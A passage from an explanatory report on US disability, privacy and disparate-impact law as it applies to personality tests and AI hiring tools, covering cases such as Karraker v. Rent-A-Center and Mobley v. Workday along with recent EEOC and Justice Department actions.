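Random error also makes less extreme products look fairer, because it makes them worse at telling people apart. If two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on a trait, a perfectly reliable test that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group gives an impact ratio of 0.63. If reliability falls to 0.44, the figure for Aon's "Awareness" scale, the measured gap shrinks to about 0.2 and the ratio rises to about 0.75.

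Pooling customers' results can also hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose one employer passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another passes 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. The vendor's combined audit shows 90 of 200 passing for each sex, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1, but at each employer the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5. Such opposite disparities can easily arise when customers choose their own ideal profiles.

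Josh Bersin, an analyst of the personnel industry, told SHRM that most of the tools he had seen were "EEOC-compliant but not 'performance validated'". Even "EEOC-compliant" is generous, because the EEOC does not certify tests. Reliability gets even less attention. Rhea and colleagues found that several influential approaches to auditing algorithms did not consider it at all. Stoyanovich (2023), one of those colleagues, told New York City's rule-makers that job seekers should help design and test the labels that explain such tools to applicants.

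### What to ask for before buying

The ACLU offers a useful model in ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), short documents that set out what is known about each Aon tool and what remains unknown. Gerchick, in *The critical role of research in the fight for algorithmic accountability*, explains that the ACLU adapted the format from one that AI researchers had proposed for describing automated systems. An employer can turn each unknown into a request:

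- The full technical manual for the version on sale, with a list of changes since the vendor collected its evidence. A brochure is no substitute.
- Retest results for every trait and for the combined score. For interviews, people should have given fresh answers the second time, and for CV tools the vendor should have scored different documents from the same person.
- A study linking scores to job performance in similar work, with the number of people, the measure of performance and the correlation before any corrections. SHRM reports that one vendor, Talent Select AI, cites a validation study of 66,000 participants, but a large sample is no help if nobody compared the scores with later performance.
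- A description of the people whose data trained the software, and whether it learned to match their own answers or other people's impressions of them.
- Pass rates by group at the cut-off the employer intends to use, with the raw numbers, separate results for each customer and a count of those who dropped out.
- The names and qualifications of whoever reviewed the test for disability, what they changed, and what alternative an applicant can request.
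- A list of every outside source the software consults about an applicant, with proof that corrections and opt-outs work.

The contract should also let the employer submit its own test cases and publish the results. If the vendor refuses, the employer can still try the product on its current staff, whose work it already knows, before using it to reject anyone.

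## When does a personality test break disability or privacy law?

The main US law on this is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, which covers employers with 15 or more staff. It bars medical examinations and questions about disability, including some personality tests, until the employer has made a conditional job offer. Other tests can still be unlawful if they screen out a disabled applicant who could do the job. Some states also have their own privacy rules. An employer that buys a test usually can't pass the legal risk to the vendor.

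### What an employer may ask before a job offer

Employers used to ask about health on application forms, and a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the reason was an illness or a lack of experience. The ADA makes employers judge qualifications first. After a conditional offer, an employer may ask about health and require medical tests if it does so for everyone entering that kind of job. If it then withdraws the offer, the applicant has a much better idea why.

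The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) explains where the line falls. A question is disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. An employer may ask how many days an applicant was absent last year, because people miss work for many reasons, but not how many days they were sick. A medical examination is a test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. Eight factors help to identify one:

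- whether a health professional, or someone trained by one, gives the test
- whether such a person interprets the results
- whether its design is meant to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health
- whether the employer is trying to find out about the applicant's health
- whether it is invasive, such as a blood test
- whether it measures how well someone does a task or how their body responds to it
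- whether it normally takes place in a medical setting
- whether it uses medical equipment

One factor can be enough to make a test a medical examination. For example, asking applicants to carry a 30-pound box is not a medical examination, but it becomes one if the employer takes their blood pressure afterwards.

The EEOC treats its hypothetical "RUOK Test" as medical because it picks up characteristics that help identify anxiety, depression and compulsive disorders, but not its hypothetical "IFIB Personality Test", which shows only whether someone is likely to lie. It would also treat a psychological test as medical if clinicians routinely use it for diagnosis and a psychologist interprets it, even if the employer wants to learn only about tastes and habits.

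The 1995 guidance is still in force. It has no expiry date, and in August 2026 it was still on the EEOC's website with no notice of withdrawal. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines does not affect it, because those guidelines do not cover disability. Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008, so questions that once seemed harmless may now be more likely to reveal a disability. Courts often consult the guidance but don't have to follow it.

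### A clinical test scored for work

The leading case is about three brothers, Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker, who worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. To be considered for promotion, they had to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose psychiatric disorders. One of the true-or-false statements was "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from." The company scored all the tests together and ruled out anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations", which included all three brothers.

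Rent-A-Center replied that it used the MMPI only to measure personality. A psychologist testified that the test can be scored clinically or vocationally, and the trial court found that the company had used the vocational scoring. No psychologist had interpreted the brothers' answers. The company compared a high depression score to the sadness people feel when their team loses the World Series.

The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected this defence in *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center*. Judge Evans (2005) asked why a company would refuse to promote somebody for feeling sad on the day of the test, and reasoned that the test either predicted management ability very badly or measured something more lasting than mood. He accepted that a high score on the paranoia scale doesn't prove that a person has paranoid personality disorder. But someone with the disorder would probably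 get a high score and could lose the promotion because of it, however the company scored the test. The court held that the MMPI was a medical examination because its designers meant it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness and because it hurt the job prospects of people with a mental disability.

The ruling has limits. Both sides agreed to treat the promotion tests as if they came before a job offer. Rent-A-Center also chose not to argue that the test was job-related, because it wanted a ruling that the ADA did not regulate the MMPI at all. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A 2008 post in MTTLR, a University of Michigan law journal, sided with the Seventh Circuit over a conflicting 1998 Eighth Circuit decision that had accepted the MMPI for screening police applicants.

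*Karraker* is hard to apply to most personality tests because it relied on design and effect together. A Big Five questionnaire may well lower the scores of people with depression, but it wasn't designed to diagnose depression. The decision doesn't settle whether effect alone is enough.

Who interprets a personality test can matter as much as its content. In 2015 Target agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle an EEOC claim over its hiring tests for professional jobs. According to MPR News' *Target Corp. to pay $2.8M discrimination settlement* (2015), the EEOC concluded that an assessment by psychologists broke the ban on medical examinations before a job offer. The EEOC also objected to three other tests because their results differed by race and sex. Target settled, so no court ruled on the assessment.

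### Questions about faith and sex

Target had faced a different legal challenge in California, before the ADA's employment rules took effect. It required applicants for store security jobs to take the "Psychscreen", which had 704 true-or-false statements from the MMPI and another inventory, including "I believe in the second coming of Christ" and "I am very strongly attracted by members of my own sex". A firm of psychologists used the answers to rate applicants on five traits, including emotional stability and dependability, and advised Target whether to hire them. Target never saw the individual answers.

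In 1989, Sibi Soroka and two other applicants for security guard jobs at Target sued over its personality test. Soroka had been hired, and the other two had not. Target wanted to keep risky people out of 300 security jobs among its 20,000 positions in California. It had never formally validated the test, though it had tried it on 17 or 18 of its more successful guards. Soroka's side suggested that the test turned away 61% of qualified applicants. Target's experts disputed the criticisms, and a company vice president told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that police agencies widely used such tests.

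California's constitution makes privacy an inalienable right, which binds private companies as well as the government. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation* (1991), Justice Reardon held that job applicants have as much privacy protection as employees. Target therefore needed a compelling interest and had to show that its questions were relevant to the job. It had a real interest in hiring emotionally stable guards, but no evidence that religion or sexual orientation was related to stability. The court also found that Soroka would probably win under state laws on employment discrimination and political activity.

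The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corp* (1991) never became binding law. The state's Supreme Court took up the case in January 1992, which superseded the opinion, and dismissed its review as moot in November 1993, after Target had settled. Multinational Monitor's *Names in the News* (1993) reported that the settlement set up a $1.3 million fund for about 2,500 applicants, with at least $500 for each, and required Target to destroy the test records. In 1994 the state's Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* that private organisations don't always need a compelling interest to justify an intrusion on privacy. A California applicant today would need to rely on that standard.

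Reardon's relevance requirement is harder to use against an inferred personality score, because the applicant has no test statement to challenge as irrelevant to guarding a shop.

### Kyle Behm and the question about optimism

Most personality tests for hourly jobs are much shorter than the MMPI and contain nothing as alarming. Seven companies rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, after he applied online for hourly work in 2012, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* He had taken time off college for mental health treatment, according to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, which retells the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's account. The tests that job seekers took at the time included statements such as "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes."

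His father, Roland Behm, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges with the EEOC. The agency added the complaints against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an investigation it had already begun into whether personality tests discriminate against people with depression or bipolar disorder. It does not appear to have published a finding on either company. Lowe's, another of the seven, changed its online screening in December 2017 to make it easier to consider people with mental health disabilities, and announced the change with the Bazelon Center, a disability rights group. The charges seem to have led to some reform but no ruling on whether such tests are legal.

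*Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* (Ellin, 2012) describes an earlier dispute over Kroger's test. Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied in 2007 to work at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia and took a 50-question test meant to predict whether she would be friendly and communicate well with customers. A friendliness test is very different from a medical diagnosis, so her case shows why the ban on medical examinations protects only some disabled applicants.

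Under a separate ADA rule, an employer may not use a criterion that screens out a person because of a disability unless the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer has to show that a reasonable accommodation, such as a quieter desk or a different test format, would not solve the problem. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) applied both rules to hiring software. In its main example, a personality test asks whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic". The question is not disability-related, even though pessimism may be linked to mental illness. But if someone with major depression answers no and loses the job as a result, the employer may have screened them out unlawfully.

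A test that looks for applicants who resemble an employer's most successful staff might give a person with post-traumatic stress disorder a low score on the ability to ignore distractions. That score may accurately predict how the person would perform in a noisy office, but not how they would perform there with noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer might have to allow. An ordinary validation study won't catch this error because it measures how people perform under typical conditions.

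The EEOC also warned that vendors who call a product "bias-free" usually mean free of bias by characteristics such as race or sex, not disability. It suggested that employers measure a skill directly rather than through traits associated with it. For example, it said employers hiring someone to write reports should avoid software that compares applicants' personalities with those of successful report writers. Tools that match candidates to an ideal employee work in a similar way.

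The EEOC removed this document from its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund still hosts a copy. Employers now have less official advice and may expect less enforcement, but their duties are the same because the 2022 document had no legal force and only explained how existing rules applied. Congress has not changed the statute, and an applicant can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC.

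### Who answers for the test

The ADA applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. A lawyer writing on JD Supra concludes that it doesn't cover a company that only develops a tool, so the employer is liable. The EEOC also said in 2022 that an employer is responsible in many cases for what its vendor does. If an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition makes the test difficult, that can count as a request to the employer for accommodation, even if the vendor never passes it on.

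Investigators may struggle to get information from vendors. In May 2026 the EEOC asked a federal court to enforce subpoenas against Psychological Dimensions, a firm that assessed applicants for a Colorado sheriff's office. *When Pre-Employment Assessments Trigger EEOC Scrutiny* (Pryor and Alfheim, 2026) reports that the agency wanted to examine four questions about past discrimination complaints and legal proceedings, out of about 430 on a test given before the job offer. The judge refused on 3 June because the applicant's complaint was about a psychological interview after the offer. The EEOC would need a different complaint to find out whether any other questions on the test are medical.

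Campaigners have therefore started to challenge vendors directly. The ACLU (2024) brought class-wide EEOC charges against both Aon and an employer that used its tests. In 2025 it joined a complaint to the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency over HireVue interviews at the software company Intuit. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), the complaint alleges that the technology works worse for deaf and non-white applicants.

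In the newest complaint, dated 6 October 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria, one of the questionnaire sellers, mainly over Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence". Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that this closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism, so Emotify probably counts as a medical or psychological examination under the ADA and California law. It also argues that the test is likely to exclude qualified autistic people. Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly by 6 December 2026.

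An ACLU lawyer overstated the law in calling such tests "patently unlawful" early in hiring. Emotify asks people to perform a task, which favours Criteria under the EEOC's factors, and recognising emotions could be relevant to some jobs. *Karraker* involved a clinical inventory, whereas the ACLU argues that Emotify resembles one. The claim that Emotify screens out autistic people looks more promising, but it depends on how they score and which jobs the test is used for.

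### Lie detectors and face scans

An employer that tests only for honesty probably doesn't violate the ADA, but the same test could be illegal in Massachusetts. State law there forbids employers to use lie detectors, which it defines to include polygraphs, other devices and written examinations that claim to assess a person's honesty. Job application forms must carry a notice of the ban.

Brendan Baker, a job applicant, sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law in 2023. He alleged that CVS had him record a HireVue interview with questions about integrity, and that Affectiva's emotion-recognition software analysed the recording to help score him on traits such as conscientiousness and honesty. CVS had not given him the notice. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024. The parties appear to have settled later that year, so no court decided whether an AI-scored interview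 is a lie detector. Massachusetts employers should still be wary of any product marketed as measuring integrity.

Two Illinois laws regulate how employers collect and handle data, but not the quality of the resulting score. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 a federal judge in Chicago allowed a class action against HireVue over face scans to proceed. The Act excludes photographs and writing samples, although courts have held that a face scan made from a photograph can still be covered.

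Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in 2020. Before an employer uses AI to analyse a recorded interview, it must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get consent. Applicants can have the recording deleted within 30 days. The Act sets no penalty, which makes it much weaker than the biometric law, and neither law would help the people who sent in the forty cover letters.

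### Rating emotional stability from a cover letter

Suppose the recruiter asks a chat model to rate each letter writer's emotional stability from 1 to 5. Most of the EEOC's factors suggest that this is not a medical examination. No clinician is involved, the process is not invasive, and the setting is not medical. Emotional stability is also an ordinary personality trait, not a diagnosis. The employer could argue that if it may ask whether friends find an applicant optimistic, it may also judge the tone of a letter.

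The fact that the recruiter hasn't asked the applicants anything is a weaker defence than it looks. An employer can't avoid the rule just because applicants supply a sample instead of answering questions. When a handwriting analyst asked the EEOC whether employers could use handwriting analysis before an offer, the agency applied its usual factors.

One argument for treating an emotional stability score as medical is that the longer questionnaires measure anxiety and depression as parts of the trait. In Target's Psychscreen, "emotional stability" was one of the ratings that psychologists based on clinical questions. An applicant might also explain a career gap by mentioning treatment for depression, and the model could give them a low score as a result. In *Karraker*, the court counted this kind of effect as one of the two things that made a test medical.

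The other half, design, depends largely on the recruiter. A publisher writes a questionnaire years before an employer buys it, but a chat model has no set purpose until someone types a request. "Rate how calmly this person would handle complaints" is a request about work. "Flag anyone who seems anxious or depressed" is very close to the EEOC's RUOK Test. The second request may also break the rule that an employer can't ask a third party what it couldn't ask the applicant. The EEOC had in mind friends, former employers and record services, which may know something about the person, while a chat model can only guess, but the employer is trying to learn the same thing in both cases.

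No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. Asking only for a score is probably not a medical examination, but asking the system to flag depression probably is. A recruiter could also move from the first to the second by accident, by asking why a letter scored 2 and getting an answer about possible signs of depression.

The screen-out rule is a bigger problem for the employer, because it applies whether or not the test is medical. An applicant with depression who was rejected over a low score could argue that the illness lowered it, and the employer would have to show that the score was job-related. For this trait, multiplying the chat models' best possible agreement with the questionnaire in the 555 interviews (0.15) by the questionnaire's correlation with job performance (0.09) gives an estimated correlation between the models' scores and job performance of about 0.01. At that level,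 the scores would rank a random pair of applicants correctly about 50.4% of the time. They might not single out people with depression either, which would make the applicant's case harder to prove, but the employer would have almost no evidence to justify the rejection.

The employer could more safely find out who stays calm under pressure by asking every applicant to describe how they would do part of the job, such as dealing with an angry customer, and scoring the answers. Applicants would then know what the employer was assessing, and could ask for a different format if a disability got in the way. The people who sent the forty letters can't ask for an accommodation in a test they don't know about. They also have only 180 days to file a charge about it, or 300 in states with their own discrimination agencies.

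## When is a personality screen unlawful because of its unequal results?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It also covers disparate impact, which means a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The federal government stopped enforcing this part of the law in 2025 and now disputes what it means. But Congress hasn't changed the law, and rejected applicants can still sue.

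### From Griggs to the three-step test

The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black and white workers in separate jobs. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it added a written test to its requirements for better jobs, which also included a high school diploma. Both requirements shut out Black workers far more often than white workers, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance".

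In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win by requiring the worker to prove that the employer had no good business reason. Congress put that burden back on the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the theory, still gives a clear account of the steps a case now follows:

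1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employer with no evidence about its personality test should lose at the second step, since the applicant doesn't have to prove that the test is useless.

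### What counts as evidence

Under the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a test with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it in one of three ways. A criterion study shows that people with higher scores do the job better. Content validation shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation shows that the test measures a characteristic and that this characteristic matters for success in the job.

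Content validation is the cheapest method, but the Guidelines don't allow it for tests of personality and other traits. Construct validation normally needs criterion studies as well, so an employer that uses a conscientiousness score will normally have to compare scores with job performance. The result also has to be statistically significant. The average correlation for conscientiousness questionnaires, before corrections, is 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an employer would need scores and performance ratings for about 300 people, and few employers have that many in one job.

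An employer can rely on someone else's study if the jobs are substantially the same, so a vendor's study of call-centre staff might support a screen for another call centre but not for accountants. Courts give the Guidelines weight but don't always require a formal study. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices wrote that employers need not produce one even to defend a standardised test. But an employer without a study needs some other convincing evidence that the test picks better workers.

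### Target, Best Buy and CVS

The EEOC has objected to the unequal results of tests at three large retailers. In its 2015 settlement with Target, it found that three tests for professional jobs screened out Black and Asian applicants and women at higher rates and were not sufficiently job-related. It also faulted Target for not keeping the records needed to measure the effect. The agency does not appear to have named the three tests, so the settlement is weak evidence about personality screens in particular.

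The EEOC's findings on Best Buy and CVS are more relevant. In 2018 the agency announced settlements with both companies after finding reasonable cause to believe that their personality tests had an adverse impact by race and national origin, meaning that it thought discrimination more likely than not. No court reviewed the finding in any of the three cases, and the agency does not appear to have published pass rates for them.

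These findings seem at odds with the research, in which most racial gaps on personality questionnaires are negligible. This could be because retailers receive so many applications that even a small gap is statistically significant. They may also weight sociability heavily or set a high cut-off, either of which widens the gap.

### The federal retreat

In January 2025 the EEOC took down its disability guidance on hiring software and a 2023 paper on Title VII that had warned employers they could be liable for a test designed by a vendor. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed.

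The employment law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that within a month the EEOC had dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims. In September it told its offices to close the remaining investigations. In June 2026 the agency confirmed in a new enforcement plan that it would prioritize intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

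For AI tools, the EEOC's retreat mainly removed the threat of enforcement. According to Seyfarth, the agency had never sued an employer over its use of AI, even before the executive order. Applicants lose more when employers use ordinary questionnaires. Target, Best Buy and CVS all had to answer to the EEOC, which could demand their hiring data. A rejected applicant cannot do that before filing a lawsuit.

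EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June that it was unconstitutional. The opinion also supports the EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. The White House was reviewing that plan in October.

### The argument over the 2026 opinion

The Office's argument starts from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Office says that liability for unequal results gives employers a reason to adjust those results by race, and that the government may not push employers to do what it may not do itself. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination.

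To avoid striking down the statute, the Office reads it as a way to expose hidden intent to discriminate. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly. Under this reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. An applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the unequal results and identify an alternative that works equally well at no greater cost.

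The Office also argues that the validation rules are unworkable, counting 34 "essential" requirements just for documenting a criterion study. This objection is reasonable for small employers, because one with 40 staff could buy a respectable questionnaire and still have no realistic way to validate it.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, which welcomed the opinion as a step towards "a true meritocracy". That is a reasonable argument for a test that predicts performance well, but a weak one for a trait score inferred from a cover letter, because such a score may barely predict performance.

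Lawyers quoted in the same article replied that the opinion can't protect an employer from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Epstein Becker Green adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that no court had considered the new reading when the firm wrote. There are also good reasons to doubt that the opinion interprets Title VII correctly.

The Office lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, but Duke Power lost in *Griggs* over very similar requirements. The Office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation made intentional discrimination a serious possibility. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it.

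The text of the 1991 Act is a bigger obstacle. It requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and Title VII defines that word to include persuading the court. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to restoring the rule that Congress had just overturned. The Act lets an applicant win if the employer either fails to justify the practice or refuses a better alternative, but the Office requires proof of an alternative in every case.

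The Office could reply that the Constitution overrides the most natural reading of a statute. Only the Supreme Court can settle that. Legal scholars and lawyers told Bloomberg that the opinion lays the groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Until the Court rules, judges will decide for themselves how much of the opinion's reasoning to accept.

### What an applicant can still use

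An applicant can still sue alone after filing a charge. Someone who wins a disparate impact case under Title VII can receive back pay, a court order and legal fees, but not compensatory or punitive damages. Few lawyers will take one person's case for that, so most serious challenges are likely to be class actions.

Age claims fall under a separate statute, and the Office expressly left them out of its opinion because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

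State law has become more important. New York and New Jersey expanded disparate impact liability in December 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green, and Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write it into their statutes. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it. On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued their own guidance on it.

Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer at the personnel company Engage PEO, told Bloomberg that lawsuits over what employers do now are unlikely to reach a decision before President Trump's term ends. An employer that stops checking its pass rates in 2026 may have to defend them under a different administration, without the data it would need under either reading of the law.

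Title VII gives a defence to anyone who relies in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't qualify, because the EEOC didn't write it. If the EEOC formally adopted the same reading, employers might be able to use the defence.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 in the morning. Many of the applications required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. He said these tests were likely to reveal mental health conditions and screen out people who have them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

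In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software and that the discrimination laws apply to employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants, a job employers traditionally do themselves.

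Lin tested Workday's position by supposing that a vendor built a tool to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college, without its customers knowing. The customers would have no intent to discriminate, so if the law didn't reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She saw no difference between handing the decision to software and handing it to a person. But she dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

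This makes vendors easier to sue than the wording of the disability law suggests. But the ruling depends on the software taking part in the decision, so it doesn't make every test publisher liable. A company that sells a questionnaire and leaves the employer to interpret the scores has a better defence than one whose product sends the rejection.

On 6 March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age law lets only existing employees, not applicants, bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reports. The order only allowed claims to continue, so Heather Bussing's summary of it in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, "not much, carry on", is fair. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's list of events in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

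The next ruling could matter more to anyone challenging a personality test. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor that runs its bias tests through its lawyers may therefore be able to advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people it screened.

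On 22 June, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* notes that under this law Workday would be responsible for its own conduct, even if its customers were not liable. Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as a pattern of medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday says the lawsuit's claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

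The main question in the case is now whether the plaintiffs can sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

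That comparison would damage the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, but it comes from Workday, and the plaintiffs had not yet answered it in court. "Rejection or silence" is a crude measure, because most applicants for any job get one or the other. A useful comparison would need the share of applicants who reached an interview at each kind of employer. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The case may not settle much about personality scores, because none of the three features now in dispute is a personality test. They match CVs to vacancies or find past applicants for recruiters. For someone rejected by a personality screen, the most useful part of the case is the ruling that a vendor can be an employer's agent.

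### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, without alleging discrimination. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like the background checks employers buy, and that Eightfold broke the Act by not treating them that way.

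The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer report fits personality profiling well. It covers information from a reporting agency that bears on, among other things, a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", if somebody uses it for a purpose such as hiring. The complaint alleges that Eightfold's profiles include descriptions such as "team player" and "introvert". Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

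If a court accepts the argument, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of it, the employer would have to give them a copy and a chance to dispute it, including any inferred scores that are now hidden from them. These duties would apply even if the score were accurate and every group passed at the same rate.

It is difficult to determine whether a software vendor is a reporting agency, which the Act defines as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor that adds outside data to an application looks more like one than a vendor that only processes what the employer uploads. The case of a recruiter who pastes forty cover letters into a chat model is even further from the definition, because the recruiter supplies all the information and asks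 for the evaluation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a broad view of the Act in 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew it in 2025.

### State and city rules on automated hiring

New York City's bias audit law, enforced since 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, including an inferred personality score, if that output substantially assists or replaces the employer's own judgment. Under the city's rules, "substantially assist" means roughly that the score outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision, so an employer that treats it as one minor factor can fall outside the law. Employers covered by the law must publish the results of an independent audit from the past year and notify applicants.

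The audit can also understate the gap between groups on a shortlist. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores 0.3 standard deviations apart. The audit would report a ratio of about 0.79. If the employer interviewed everyone above a cut-off that only the top fifth of the higher-scoring group passed, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates would be 0.63. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

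Enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city agency responsible. The agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 in the same group.

California's rules, in force since October 2025, are more useful to an applicant. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems, such as software that measures personality traits, attitude or "cultural fit", or that analyses facial expressions and word choice in interviews. Employers must keep the data for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and how well, which gives employers a reason to test and to disclose the testing.

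In 2024 Colorado passed a broader act that would have required AI developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate a narrower replacement, so a Colorado employer should check the current text.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend it. Mills reports that a Connecticut law effective from October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers there would not be able to excuse a bad personality score by saying that the software produced it.

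### One screen under two readings

Suppose an employer hiring sales staff buys a personality questionnaire and scores it mainly for sociability. The employer has no validation study. Of 1,000 white applicants, 200 pass, compared with 126 of 1,000 Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 12.6% ÷ 20%, or 0.63. A rejected Black applicant sues under Title VII.

Under the older reading, she can easily meet the first step. The ratio is far below 0.8, and the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. Courts usually accept two or three as enough to rule out chance. The employer then has to justify the test. General research doesn't help much, since extraversion questionnaires correlate with job performance at only about 0.10 across all jobs. Unless the vendor has a good study of similar sales jobs, the employer will probably lose.

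The cost might still be modest. If Black applicants' pass rate had matched white applicants', 74 more of them would have passed. If the employer hired one in ten of those who passed, the difference comes to about seven jobs, and a court could divide the back pay for those jobs among the people rejected.

Under the 2026 opinion, she can still show that the questionnaire caused the gap, because her numbers come from that stage alone. But the court would presume that the test was job-related. The employer could say that sociable people make better salespeople, which is plausible enough to meet the Office's standard without data.

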